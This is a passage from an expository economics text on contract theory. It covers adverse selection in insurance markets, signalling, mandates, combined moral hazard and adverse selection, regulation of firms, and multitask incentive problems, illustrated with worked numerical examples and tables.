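| Hidden risks, separate policies | 82.0 | 68 |

Each figure is the certain wealth that the customer would find equally good. As in the single principal's menu, one type gets an efficient contract and the other gets too little. But here competition leaves the insurers no profit, and the high-risk customers get no rent. They are exactly as well off as they would be if there were no low-risk customers. Each low-risk customer loses 2, and nobody gains it. Rothschild and Stiglitz remark that if high-risk people admitted they were high-risk, others would gain and nobody would lose.

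### Why there may be no equilibrium

Now let λ be the share of customers who are high-risk. Full cover for everyone would cost an average of 16 + 16λ and leave each customer with 84 − 16λ. High-risk customers would always prefer this to 68. Low-risk customers would prefer it to their separate policy if

84 − 16λ > 82.03, or λ < 0.123

If fewer than about one customer in eight is high-risk, an insurer could attract everyone with a single policy and still make a small profit, so the separate policies are not an equilibrium. A single policy with partial cover can do the same when the high-risk share is as large as 16.5 per cent, because low-risk customers would rather give up some cover than pay more than it costs to insure them.

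But a pooled policy cannot be an equilibrium either. Suppose one customer in ten is high-risk. The break-even pooled policy that low-risk customers like best pays 44 after a loss and costs 12.1. A rival can then offer a policy that pays 36 and costs 9.5.

| | Low-risk customer | High-risk customer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 82.0 | 68 |
| Pooled policy: 44 of cover for 12.1 | 82.7 | 77.6 |
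| Rival policy: 36 of cover for 9.5 | 83.0 | 75.9 |

Only low-risk customers switch to the rival. They cost it 9 on average, so it makes a profit of 0.5 on each. The first insurer is left with high-risk customers who cost 22 each and pay 12.1. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that every pooled policy is vulnerable in this way. Low-risk customers are less likely to need the cover, so they will give some up for a smaller discount than high-risk customers would accept.

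When few customers are high-risk, neither separate nor pooled policies can last, so the market has no equilibrium. This is also more likely when the two groups have similar risks or when customers are very averse to risk. If risks vary continuously across otherwise identical customers, there is never an equilibrium.

Separate policies may be inefficient even when they survive. Suppose a fifth of customers are high-risk. One insurer could sell them full cover for 30.1 instead of 32, and sell low-risk customers 17.4 of cover for 4.8, slightly more than that cover costs to provide. Cheaper full cover makes the other policy less tempting to high-risk customers, so the insurer can offer low-risk customers more cover. Both types are better off, though low-risk customers only barely, and the insurer breaks even. Such a pair of policies is possible whenever high-risk customers make up less than about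 23 per cent of the market, so there is no equilibrium below that share if insurers can offer pairs.

### Replies to the problem

Most replies change what an insurer expects its competitors to do. Charles Wilson proposed that an insurer should expect others to withdraw any policy that its own offer makes unprofitable. In the example, insurers would withdraw the pooled policy once only high-risk customers held it. Those customers would then buy the rival policy, which would cost 9.9 per customer and bring in only 9.5. An insurer that foresaw this would not offer the rival policy, so the pooled policy survives.

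John Riley proposed in 1979 that insurers should instead expect others to add policies. An insurer considering the pooled policy would then foresee a rival policy taking its low-risk customers, so it would not offer the pooled policy. The separate policies therefore survive, which means the two replies lead to opposite outcomes in the same market.

Rothschild and Stiglitz call Wilson's concept a "peculiar halfway house" because in it insurers respond to competition by dropping policies but never by adding them. They also doubt that an insurer in a competitive market would consider others' reactions at all. Both points are fair, and the second also counts against Riley's approach.

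*Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2017) avoids assumptions about reactions by treating insurers as price-takers. The price of each policy on sale equals the average cost of the people who buy it. For a policy nobody buys, entry pushes the price down until some customer is almost willing to buy, but covering that customer would cost at least as much as the price. In the example, the price of 44 of cover stops falling at about 21.6 because a slightly lower price would attract only high-risk customers, who cost 22. Lowering it to 12.1 would be profitable only for an insurer who could attract most of the market, and the insurers are too small to do that.

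Azevedo and Gottlieb prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists, even when customers differ in many ways. With two risk types, it gives the same separate policies as Riley's. They acknowledge the awkward implication that low-risk customers can buy only 10.5 of cover if even one customer in a million is high-risk, but can insure fully if none are. They attribute this largely to the artificial assumption of only two types, and find that outcomes usually change smoothly in richer versions of the model.

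In a later paper, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko let insurers and customers choose what to disclose about the policies they have sold or bought. An equilibrium then always exists. Everyone buys the pooled policy that low-risk customers like best, and high-risk customers secretly buy enough extra cover, at the price for their own risk, to be fully insured. In the example, high-risk customers would pay 10 for another 20 of cover and be left with 77.9.

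The original result suggests that the outcome in an insurance market depends on details such as how quickly insurers can change their policies and whether they know what else a customer has bought. These details matter much less when no information is hidden. The result probably does not mean that real insurance markets never settle down.

### Signalling

The informed side may also act first. In Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, half the workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive. A level y of it costs a less productive worker y and a more productive one only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Only the more productive workers get educated if

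Less productive: 1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1

More productive: 2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2

Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore confirms employers' beliefs. The signal works only because it costs better types less. If it cost everyone the same, either all workers would acquire it or none would. Limited insurance works similarly, since low-risk customers sacrifice less by going without cover.

Signalling may leave everyone worse off. Each worker would earn the average of 1.5 if nobody signalled. When workers signal, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. If only a fifth of workers were highly productive, the wage without signalling would be 1.2, and the more productive could gain from signalling. An education standard of 1.1 would leave them with 1.45. The others would still lose, since their wage would fall from 1.2 to 1.

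The standard may also be arbitrary. Spence shows that employers could require 1.1 from men and 1.9 from women, and both standards would persist even if the two groups were equally able. He allows that signalling may have some social value if it helps put people in the right jobs, a benefit this example leaves out.

### Remedies and who pays for them

A warranty can signal quality because it costs the seller of a bad product more. Suppose repairs cost 1,000, and 10% of good cars and 50% of lemons need them. A warranty then costs the seller of a good car 100 on average and the seller of a lemon 500. If buyers pay 300 more for a car with a warranty, only good cars will have one. Owners of lemons lose whatever they gained when buyers mistook their cars for average ones. Akerlof also mentions brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere, and licences for skilled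 workers such as doctors.

Compulsory insurance prevents low-risk people from leaving the pool. Akerlof saw this as a major argument for Medicare, the American public insurance programme for the elderly. Each person might be willing to pay the expected cost of his own cover, and yet no private insurer could afford to sell it, because any price would attract too many bad risks. In the square-root example, the effects of compulsory full cover depend on how many people are high-risk:

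| Share of high-risk customers | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for everyone | 16.8 | 17.6 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Gain to a low-risk customer | 1.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −6.0 |
| Gain to a high-risk customer | 15.2 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

The gains are measured against separate policies. Full cover removes the remaining risk, so the total gain is always positive, at about 2 per low-risk customer. But low-risk customers gain only if high-risk customers make up less than an eighth of the market. If the high-risk share is above 19 per cent, low-risk customers would rather have no insurance than take part.

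Requiring everyone to buy insurance may lower total welfare if insurance is costly to run or some people place little value on it. *Empirical analyses of selection and welfare in insurance markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2023) reviews estimates from several countries. In Massachusetts, the 2006 health insurance mandate lowered the average cost of covering insured people and raised welfare by just over 4 per cent per person among those who were not poor. In Sweden, researchers found adverse selection in supplementary unemployment insurance, but many workers valued it at less than their own expected claims. A subsidy would therefore do better than a mandate there, since it would draw in more workers without forcing everyone to buy.

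A mandate for minimum cover can also lead some people to buy less cover. Azevedo and Gottlieb simulated a health insurance market in which everyone had to buy a policy that covered at least 60 per cent of expenses. Healthy people moved into the minimum policy and made it cheaper, which attracted some customers who had bought more generous cover. The mandate still raised welfare by $140 per person. A regulator who could also subsidise some policies at the expense of others could have raised it by about $280.

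Insurers can reduce adverse selection without making insurance compulsory by selling to groups. In an experiment in rural Pakistan, researchers offered hospital insurance to individuals in some villages and only to whole households in others. Selling to households removed most of the adverse selection because a family could not insure just its sickest member. The researchers estimated that, in a competitive market, household policies would cover more than three times as large a share of people as individual policies. Group insurance through employers may be less helpful to people outside the group. As Akerlof points out, people generally need to be healthy to have a job, so this insurance is least available to those who need it most.

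Governments can also enlarge the pool by forbidding insurers to charge different groups different prices. Einav and Finkelstein give an example with three types of customer:

| | Sick men | Women | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Expected cost | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Most they would pay | 30 | 20 | 7.5 |

At a single price of 6.2, insurers break even and everyone buys. If insurers may charge by sex, women pay 5, but the average cost of insuring men is 8. Healthy men refuse to pay that, and the price for the remaining men rises to 20. Banning pricing by sex therefore costs each woman 1.2 but keeps healthy men insured. With other numbers, the ban could do more harm than good, because a single price may also drive out people with low costs.

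### When the safest people buy the most

In the models so far, riskier people always want more insurance because everyone dislikes risk equally. But cautious people may both buy more insurance and take better care of themselves, in which case the lowest-risk customers are the keenest to buy. David Hemenway described this in 1990 as "propitious selection", and economists now usually call it advantageous selection.

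Advantageous selection can instead make a market too large. The average customer costs less to insure than the last one to join, so the price may be low enough to attract people who value a policy at less than the cost of insuring them. For example, suppose half the population is cautious, with expected claims of 10, and would pay 30 for a policy. The other half is careless, with expected claims of 20, and would pay 22. Each policy also costs 5 to administer, so insuring a careless person costs 25, more than the policy is worth to him. But if everyone buys, the average cost is only 20. Competition then brings the price down to 20, so careless people buy too, and each sale to them wastes 3.

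A tax of 8 on each policy would help. Careless people would drop out, and cautious people would pay 23, of which the government could return 8. A mandate would not help, because everyone already has insurance without one. If there were no administrative cost, insuring everyone would be efficient and no correction would be needed.

Researchers have found advantageous selection in American long-term care insurance, according to Einav and Finkelstein. More cautious people are more likely to buy this insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home. For private policies that supplement Medicare, the cause of advantageous selection may instead be cognitive ability, since people who make better decisions tend to buy more cover and have lower medical costs.

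## What changes when both the action and the type are hidden?

An insurer usually cannot see how skilled a driver is (his type) or how carefully he drives (his action). When both are hidden, the agent can lie about his type and also change his action, which economists call a double deviation. A menu of contracts that deters lying and slacking separately may not deter them together, so the principal cannot simply combine the solutions to the two problems.

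Suppose the landlord in the farm example cannot tell novice tenants from experienced ones. Both types get a good harvest 75 per cent of the time with care, which costs either of them 24. Without care, a novice gets a good harvest 25 per cent of the time, as before, but an experienced tenant gets one 35 per cent of the time. Because care makes less difference to an experienced tenant's harvest, he needs a larger gap between the two payments to make care worthwhile, 24/0.4 = 60 instead of 48.

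The landlord could offer novices 8 after a poor harvest and 56 after a good one, and offer experienced tenants −1 and 59. Either contract pays a careful tenant 44 on average, or 20 after his costs, which equals his outside option. An experienced tenant's average payoffs are:

| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Takes his own contract | 20 | 20 |
| Poses as a novice | 20 | 24.8 |

He gains nothing by being careless under his own contract, or by posing as a novice and being careful, but he gains 4.8 by posing as a novice and being careless. Here the landlord can easily prevent this by offering only the contract that pays −1 and 59. Both types are then willing to be careful, and she keeps her first-best payoff of 36.

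Laffont and Martimort face the same difficulty in a model of insurance. They avoid it by assuming that care reduces the risk of an accident more for high-risk drivers than for low-risk ones. Any policy that makes a low-risk driver careful then makes a high-risk driver careful too, even one who lied to get it.

### Honesty and obedience

Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, extended the revelation principle to cover hidden actions. The principal can ask the agent for his type, assign him a contract and recommend an action. She can achieve anything this way that she could with a more complicated procedure, while making it best for the agent to report his type honestly and then follow her recommendation.

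Let w_θ be the contract for type θ and a_θ the action she recommends to him. For every type θ′ he could claim to be and every action a′ he could take, the contracts must satisfy

E[w_θ(y) | a_θ, θ] − c(a_θ, θ) ≥ E[w_θ′(y) | a′, θ] − c(a′, θ)

With T types and n actions, each type can deviate in Tn − 1 ways, and (T − 1)(n − 1) of these combine a lie about its type with a different action. With five types and five actions, 16 of the 24 deviations do both.

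Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the proof in words. It follows the earlier proof for hidden types, except that the principal also works out which action the agent would have taken under the old procedure and recommends it to him. If he could gain by disobeying, his old strategy would not have been his best. Myerson describes adverse selection as the problem of getting people to be honest, and moral hazard as the problem of getting them to be obedient.

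The principal can find the best procedure by solving a linear program if she has finitely many possible decisions and the agent has finitely many possible types and actions. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to a principal who chooses from a continuous range, such as all possible payment rules.

Laffont and Martimort mention that the principal can instead work out the best action for each type under each contract and treat the resulting payoffs as the agent's preferences over contracts. She then only has to check that each type will report honestly. However, these preferences may violate the single-crossing condition even in simple models, and then she can't tell in advance which lies she needs to guard against.

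### A regulated firm

In 1986, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model of regulation that has both hidden elements but is easy to solve. A firm carries out a project at a cost of

C = θ − e

where θ is the firm's type and e is its manager's effort to cut costs. The regulator sees only C. She reimburses it and adds a fee t. If effort costs the manager e²/2, his payoff is

t − e²/2 = t − (θ − C)²/2

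Suppose θ is equally likely to be 2 or 2.5. At effort e, another unit of effort saves 1 and adds e to the manager's disutility, so the efficient effort is 1 for both types. A regulator who knew the type would set a cost target of 1 for the efficient firm (θ = 2) and 1.5 for the other, with a fee of 1/2 for each.

If she offers these contracts without knowing the type, the efficient firm poses as the other. It can meet the target of 1.5 with an effort of only 1/2, so it keeps 3/8 of the fee after the cost of its effort. More generally, if the less efficient firm has to exert effort e, the efficient firm's rent is

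e²/2 − (e − 1/2)²/2 = e/2 − 1/8

To reduce this rent, the regulator asks the less efficient firm for less effort. Per unit of effort, a small reduction loses 1 − e in surplus and lowers the efficient firm's rent by 1/2. If the two types are equally likely, she stops reducing effort when 1 − e = 1/2, so the less efficient firm exerts an effort of 1/2. The efficient firm's rent is then 1/8, because it could pose as the less efficient firm, meet the target with no effort, and keep the whole fee of 1/8.

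| | Efficient firm's effort | Other firm's effort | Efficient firm's rent | Regulator's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known type | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Full reimbursement, no fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Fixed price of 2 for both | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| Efficient cost targets | 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 1.94 |
| Best menu | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.875 |

The regulator can offer the efficient firm a fixed price of 1.625. The firm then keeps everything it saves, so it chooses an effort of 1. She reimburses the less efficient firm's cost and pays it a fee of 1/8, but deducts half of any cost above 2. Because this firm bears only half of any overrun, it chooses an effort of only 1/2. The regulator must not also let it keep half of any savings below 2, because the efficient firm would then choose this contract and earn 1/4.

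Once a firm has chosen its cost, its type determines its effort, so it has no separate action left to hide. Laffont and Martimort call this "false moral hazard". A regulator who sees the cost could deduce the effort from the type, or the type from the effort. The problem is therefore the same as that of the producer with a hidden cost, except that the regulator distorts effort instead of quantity. Mirrlees's income tax problem has a similar structure, with income equal to ability multiplied by effort.

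### When luck also matters

If chance also affects the firm's cost, the regulator can no longer deduce effort from cost and type. But *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) cites several papers from 1987 to 1992 that give conditions under which the principal does as well with this noise as without it. In those models, the agent has private information only about his cost of effort, and he does not have limited liability.

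Limited liability makes the hidden action costly to the principal again. Laffont and Martimort add it to a problem in which the producer has a hidden cost and can also make an effort to improve quality. In the earlier example, the producer's cost per unit is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and the best menu buys 8 units from a low-cost producer and 4 from a high-cost one. Suppose that effort costs him 6 and raises the chance of good quality from 1/4 to 3/4. The product is worth buying only if he makes the effort, and its average value is then V(q), as before. The principal must cover his production cost even when quality is poor, so she has to motivate him with a bonus of 12 for good quality. The bonus pays him 9 on average, which leaves him a rent of 3 after the cost of his effort.

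A low-cost producer who posed as a high-cost one would get this rent and also save 8 on production. His own contract must therefore leave him 11, so the two rents add up here. But hidden effort also changes whom the principal trades with. Buying 4 units from a high-cost producer creates a surplus of 16 before the cost of effort. She would keep 10 of this if effort were visible but keeps only 7 when it is hidden. Trading with a high-cost producer also raises a low-cost producer's rent by 8. If the two types are equally likely, she therefore trades with high-cost producers only if effort is visible.

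The two problems can also reinforce each other through risk. When only the type is hidden, an insurer gives high-risk drivers full cover and limits the cover of low-risk drivers. If drivers' care is hidden too, high-risk drivers must also bear some risk. Leaving them a rent then becomes more expensive for the insurer, so under some further assumptions she cuts the low-risk drivers' cover even more. Laffont and Martimort conclude that hidden effort worsens the distortions when the agent knows his type from the start, though they call this generalization "rather imprecise".

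The distortion can shrink if the agent acts before he learns his type. Suppose the producer signs the contract and then makes an effort that raises his chance of having a low cost from 1/4 to 1/2. Suppose also that he cannot bear a loss, whether his cost turns out to be low or high. When the two costs are equally likely, the best menu leaves a low-cost producer 8 more than a high-cost one, so the effort raises his expected rent by 2. If the effort costs him 2 or less, that menu is enough to motivate him.

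If effort costs 2.5, the difference in rents has to be 10. The principal can create this difference by buying 5 units from a high-cost producer instead of 4, which brings the quantity closer to the efficient 6. If effort costs 3, she buys 6. When only the type is hidden, she would like to cut the rent, but now it also rewards effort.

### One contract or a menu?

Gottlieb and Moreira find that when both the action and the type are hidden, a single contract is often better for the principal than a menu of contracts. In their model, both parties are risk-neutral and the agent has limited liability. If there are only two possible outputs, the principal does best by offering every type the same bonus for success, however the types differ in ability or cost of effort.

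Suppose success is worth 10 to the principal, and she offers a choice between a bonus of 4 and a safer contract with a fixed payment of 1 and a bonus of 2. An agent who succeeds 30 per cent of the time prefers the safer contract, which pays him 1.6 on average instead of 1.2. If the principal withdraws that contract, she saves 0.4 even if his behaviour stays the same. He may also work harder for the larger bonus. If his chance of success rises to 40 per cent, she gains another 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6.

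The principal benefits from withdrawing the option because, for any given effort, an agent chooses the contract that costs her the most. Limited liability keeps him from leaving when she removes it, since he can always accept the other contract and make the least demanding effort. If he were risk-averse, the safer contract would also insure him, so withdrawing it might be a mistake.

With more than two outputs, the result requires that effort shift the odds in the same pattern for every type:

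p(x | e′, θ) − p(x | e, θ) = k(e, e′, θ) · h(x)

The size of the shift, k, may depend on the type, but h(x) may not, so all types agree on which of two contracts gives stronger incentives. The restriction on h(x) is strong, but Gottlieb and Moreira show that the result usually holds under small departures from it. If higher output is also stronger evidence of effort, and the principal's profit is not allowed to fall as output rises, the best contract resembles debt. The principal takes all the output up to a fixed amount, and the agent keeps the rest.

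Gottlieb and Moreira's earlier model, in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (2011), led to only partial pooling. In the model, some agents with low chances of success receive constant pay and no rent. If agents are risk-neutral, an intermediate group also shares a contract, but their pay varies with the outcome and they earn rents.

A menu of contracts is useful when different types succeed in different ways. In a case adapted from one of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, a company employs two types of salesperson, one better at selling to hospitals and the other to schools. Each has a 1/2 chance of a sale to his preferred customers if he works and a 1/4 chance if he does not. His chance of a sale to the other customers is always 1/4, and he will work only if doing so raises his expected pay by at least 1/2. If the company could offer only one contract, it would have to pay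 2 for either kind of sale to get both types to work, an average of 1.5 per salesperson. With a menu, each chooses a contract that pays 2 only for a sale to his preferred customers, and average pay falls to 1.

### Which hidden element causes the loss?

*Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) compares five benchmarks for the principal's profit, from highest to lowest. In the first-best, she sees both the agent's type and the action. In the second, she sees only the type. In the last three she sees neither, and she can offer a menu of contracts, only a single contract, or only a single linear contract. The differences between successive benchmarks show how much profit she loses to the hidden action, the hidden type, and each restriction on the contracts she can offer.

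Another of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples shows how to use this comparison. A strong worker succeeds with probability 2/3 if he makes an effort that costs him 1. A weak worker succeeds with probability 1/3 if he makes an effort that costs him 2/3. Suppose that both always fail without effort, that success is worth 6, and that the two types are equally likely. For the salespeople, suppose each sale is worth 8 and the two types are again equally likely. The principal's average profits are then:

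| | Workers | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Type and action visible | 2.17 | 5.5 |
| Only type visible | 2.17 | 5 |
| Neither visible, menu | 2 | 5 |
| Neither visible, single contract | 2 | 4.5 |

For the salespeople, the company loses 0.5 when the action is hidden and nothing more when the type is hidden too, if it can offer a menu. For the workers, the whole loss comes from the hidden type. A principal who knows the type can pay the strong worker a bonus of 1.5 and the weak one a bonus of 2, which just cover the cost of their efforts. If she does not know the type, the strong worker also takes the bonus of 2 and earns a rent of 1/3.

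This loss comes from the hidden action and the hidden type together. If the principal could see effort but not type, she could offer a choice between a bonus of 1.5 for success and a flat wage of 2/3 for effort. The strong worker would choose the bonus and the weak one the wage, and neither would earn a rent. So she loses nothing when only the action or only the type is hidden, but she loses 0.17 when both are. In the benchmarks, the loss appears at the step where the type is hidden only because the action is already hidden by then.

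Guruganesh and colleagues also find that a menu of contracts adds nothing when there are two outcomes, but in one family of examples it earns the principal nearly twice as much as the best single contract. In one such example, there are ten types of specialist, each of whom can produce a different result worth 1 at a cost of 0.9. A generalist can produce one of the ten results at random at a cost of 0.09. One agent in ten is a generalist, and the ten types of specialist are equally common.

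Each contract in the menu pays 0.9 for a different result. The specialists choose the contracts for their own results, while the generalist can choose only one and is seldom paid. The principal earns 0.181 on average. If she offers a single contract that pays for all ten results, she also pays the generalist 0.9 every time. If she pays for fewer results, she loses some of the specialists. Either way, she earns at most 0.1. In 2020, Guruganesh and colleagues left open whether the advantage of a menu could be much larger than a factor of two.

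### An agent who can choose any odds

In these models, the agent chooses from a list of actions, each with its own probability distribution over outputs. Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, studies a risk-neutral agent with limited liability who can choose any distribution over outputs. Producing output x with certainty takes effort c(x), and choosing a distribution takes effort α, the expected value of c(x) under that distribution. An agent of type t incurs cost K_t(α). Both this cost and the marginal cost of effort are lower for the high type than for the low type.

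The principal can vary a contract's power and its range. The power, p, determines how steeply pay rises with the effort an output requires. The range is the set of outputs for which the contract pays the full p · c(x). If both contracts covered every output, the one with more power would always pay more, and both types would choose it. To offer contracts with different powers, the principal therefore has to restrict the range of at least one.

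Liu proves that the principal has three options: offer everyone a single contract that covers all outputs, exclude some high outputs from the low type's range, or exclude some low outputs from the high type's range. In the best menu, the high type's contract never has more power than the low type's. For example, a company could let its salespeople choose between a commission of 3 per unit on only the first 4 units and a commission of 2 per unit on every unit. A salesperson who expects to sell more than 6 units would choose the lower rate.

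If each additional unit of output takes more effort than the last, a single contract with a full range is best exactly when a principal who knew the types would give the high type incentives at least as strong as the low type's. A menu can differentiate between the types only by giving the low type stronger incentives, so the principal compromises by offering both the same contract.

Liu also describes two related results from 2024. Castro-Pires and colleagues found conditions under which the principal can separate the hidden-action problem from the hidden-type problem and then solve what remains as a hidden-type problem. Krähmer studied an agent who invests in his own type before the principal screens him. He found that the best menu has only finitely many options if the agent's costs have a form like the one in Liu's model.

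### Choosing a contract for how one will behave

People may choose a contract partly based on how much they expect to change their behaviour under it. The experienced tenant, for example, posed as a novice only because he intended to be careless. Einav, Finkelstein and three colleagues called this "selection on moral hazard" in a 2013 study of employees' health insurance.

Suppose two equally common types of patient are equally healthy, and each would spend an average of 1,000 a year on medical care without insurance. With full insurance, the first type would still spend 1,000, but the second would spend 1,600. The value of the extra care to the second type falls steadily from its full price to nothing, so the extra 600 is worth 300 to him. Each type would also pay 100 to be rid of the risk.

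| | Steady patient | Responsive patient |
|---|---|---|
| Most he would pay for full cover | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| Insurer's cost of full cover | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Most he would pay for half cover | 575 | 650 |
| Insurer's cost of half cover | 500 | 650 |

At a premium of up to 1,100, both types buy full cover, and the insurer pays out 1,300 on average. At a higher premium, only responsive patients buy it, and they cost her 1,600 each. No premium covers her costs, so she cannot sell full cover without a loss, even to steady patients, who value it at more than it costs her to provide. A medical examination would not help her, because the two types are equally healthy.

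The insurer can do better by paying only half of each bill. A responsive patient then spends 1,300 instead of 1,600. Paying half still removes three-quarters of the cost of risk, because that cost rises with the square of what the patient pays. At a premium of 575, both types are willing to buy and the insurer breaks even. Making patients share the cost limits their extra spending and makes insurance less attractive to those who would spend the most extra.

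## Why are real contracts weaker and simpler than the optimal ones?

Contracts that are optimal in theory rely on exact knowledge of the agent and his work, and some look strange. Real contracts are usually much simpler. Many employees earn the same salary whatever they produce, and sales agents often earn a fixed percentage of each sale.

For example, suppose a project can be poor, good or excellent, worth 0, 10 or 12 to the principal. If the agent makes no effort, the chances of these results are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. If he makes an effort, which costs him 0.84, they are 20, 41 and 39 per cent. The agent is risk-neutral, his outside option is zero, and no payment can be negative. Effort raises the chance of a good result slightly more than that of an excellent one, so the principal's best contract pays 4 for a good result and nothing for an excellent one.

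Now suppose she has the last two figures the wrong way round, and effort really leads to a good result 39 per cent of the time and an excellent one 41 per cent. Effort then raises the agent's expected pay by only 0.76, so he makes none. A contract that gives him a fifth of the project's value costs her slightly more but works in both cases. Her average payoffs are:

| | Good result 41%, excellent 39% | Good result 39%, excellent 41% |
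|---|---|---|
| Pays 4 for a good result only | 7.14 | 3.60 |
| Pays 4 for an excellent result only | 3.60 | 7.18 |
| Pays a fifth of the value | 7.02 | 7.06 |

Dütting and colleagues list lower pay for better results and sensitivity to small errors among the general shortcomings of optimal contracts. Guruganesh and colleagues add that an optimal contract may pay the agent more for a result than it is worth. An action the principal did not foresee can also do great damage, as Carroll warned about contracts that pay only for the highest output.

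Many people earn a flat salary, and a better explanation than fragility alone is that much of their work is hard to measure.

### Work that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to focus on the basic skills the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught trying to improve her own rating by giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.

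In their model, the agent puts effort a₁ into work that the principal can measure and a₂ into work that she cannot. She sees x = a₁ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ², and pays him k + αx. His cost of effort is C(a₁, a₂). Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to her of a little more of each kind of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each kind rises as he does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which doing more of one raises the marginal cost of the other. If his risk aversion is r and he does some of both kinds of work, the best rate of pay is

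α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Without the second task, this becomes the single-task formula, where only risk weakens incentives. When there is a second task, each extra unit of measured work leads the agent to do C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer units of unmeasured work, and the principal loses B₂ for each unit dropped.

Suppose the agent willingly puts one unit of effort into each task for a flat wage, and departing from this costs him

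C = [(a₁ − 1)² + (a₂ − 1)² + (a₁ − 1)(a₂ − 1)]/2

For every extra unit of measured work, he then does half a unit less of the other. Suppose also that there is no noise and that measured work is worth 1 per unit to the principal. The surplus depends on the value of the unmeasured work:

| Pay per measured unit | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Surplus if unmeasured work is worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 |
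|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 |

The principal chooses the rate that maximises the surplus, as in the single-task model. If unmeasured work is worth nothing, she should pay the full value of 1 per measured unit. If it is worth 1, she should pay 0.5. If it is worth 2, any bonus makes her worse off, so a flat wage is best even though she can measure the first task perfectly.

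If the unmeasured work were worth more than 2, the formula would give a negative rate, so the agent would lose pay for producing more. But an agent who can freely hide or spoil output would avoid that loss, so the principal's best option would be a flat wage. If instead doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the principal should pay more for measured work than its own value would justify.

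#### When any bonus is too much

The case for a flat wage is even stronger when the agent can shift his attention freely between tasks, so that the burden of the work depends only on the total attention he gives. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home builders, whose contracts rarely include a bonus or penalty for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive.

Suppose a builder on a fixed fee willingly gives a job ten hours of attention and does not mind how he divides them between workmanship and punctuality. The job's value is the number of hours spent on one multiplied by the number spent on the other, so five hours on each gives 25. If the owner pays even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder earns more from an hour spent on punctuality than from one spent on workmanship, so he spends all ten hours on punctuality and the job is worth nothing. If she instead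 penalises punctuality, he spends no time on it, and the job is again worth nothing. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder is risk-neutral.

Commercial construction contracts often do include deadlines with penalties. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is because commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check its quality. Another plausible reason they mention is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel the deadline.

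Their result depends on the agent doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Most models of hidden action assume that he would do none, in which case a flat wage would leave the principal with nothing. The multitask explanation is therefore most convincing for people who take some pride or pleasure in their work, or who would be bored doing nothing.

#### Who owns the asset

How strong the agent's incentives should be may also depend on who owns the equipment or business he uses. Because the condition of an asset is hard to measure, a tenant who works the landlord's cattle, for example, may wear them out if his pay depends heavily on the harvest. An agent who owns the asset may instead be too careful with it and produce too little. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore predict flat pay for employees and strong incentives for independent contractors.

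Fast-food chains fit this pattern. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, franchisees paid the company at most 10 per cent of their sales, while the managers of similar outlets owned by the company typically had no explicit incentive pay. Sales forces in the electronics industry fit it too. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. This evidence does not rule out other explanations, since Prendergast's theory of delegation also predicts strong incentives for franchisees.

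Besides weakening incentive pay, the principal can put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, and pay a strong bonus only in the first. She can also restrict what an employee does besides his main work. An employer needs such rules more for an official on a fixed salary than for a salesperson on commission, because the official has less reason to return to work after a private errand.

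### Measures that reward the wrong effort

A performance measure may cover all of the agent's work and still encourage effort where it is less valuable to the principal. George Baker analysed this problem in 1992. In a version of his model described by Holmstrom and Milgrom, the agent works under varying circumstances that the principal cannot tell apart. He works hardest when effort raises the measure most, which may not be when it benefits her most.

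Suppose a salesperson can sell to suitable customers or to unsuitable ones, who will later return the product. A sale to a suitable customer is worth 2 to the firm, and a sale to an unsuitable one is worth nothing. Making a₁ suitable sales and a₂ unsuitable ones costs him (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The firm can count only total sales, so it pays the same commission α on each. He then makes α sales of each kind, and the surplus is 2α − α². The best commission is 1, which gives a surplus of 1. If the firm could tell the customers apart, it would have him make two sales to suitable customers and none to the others, for a surplus of 2.

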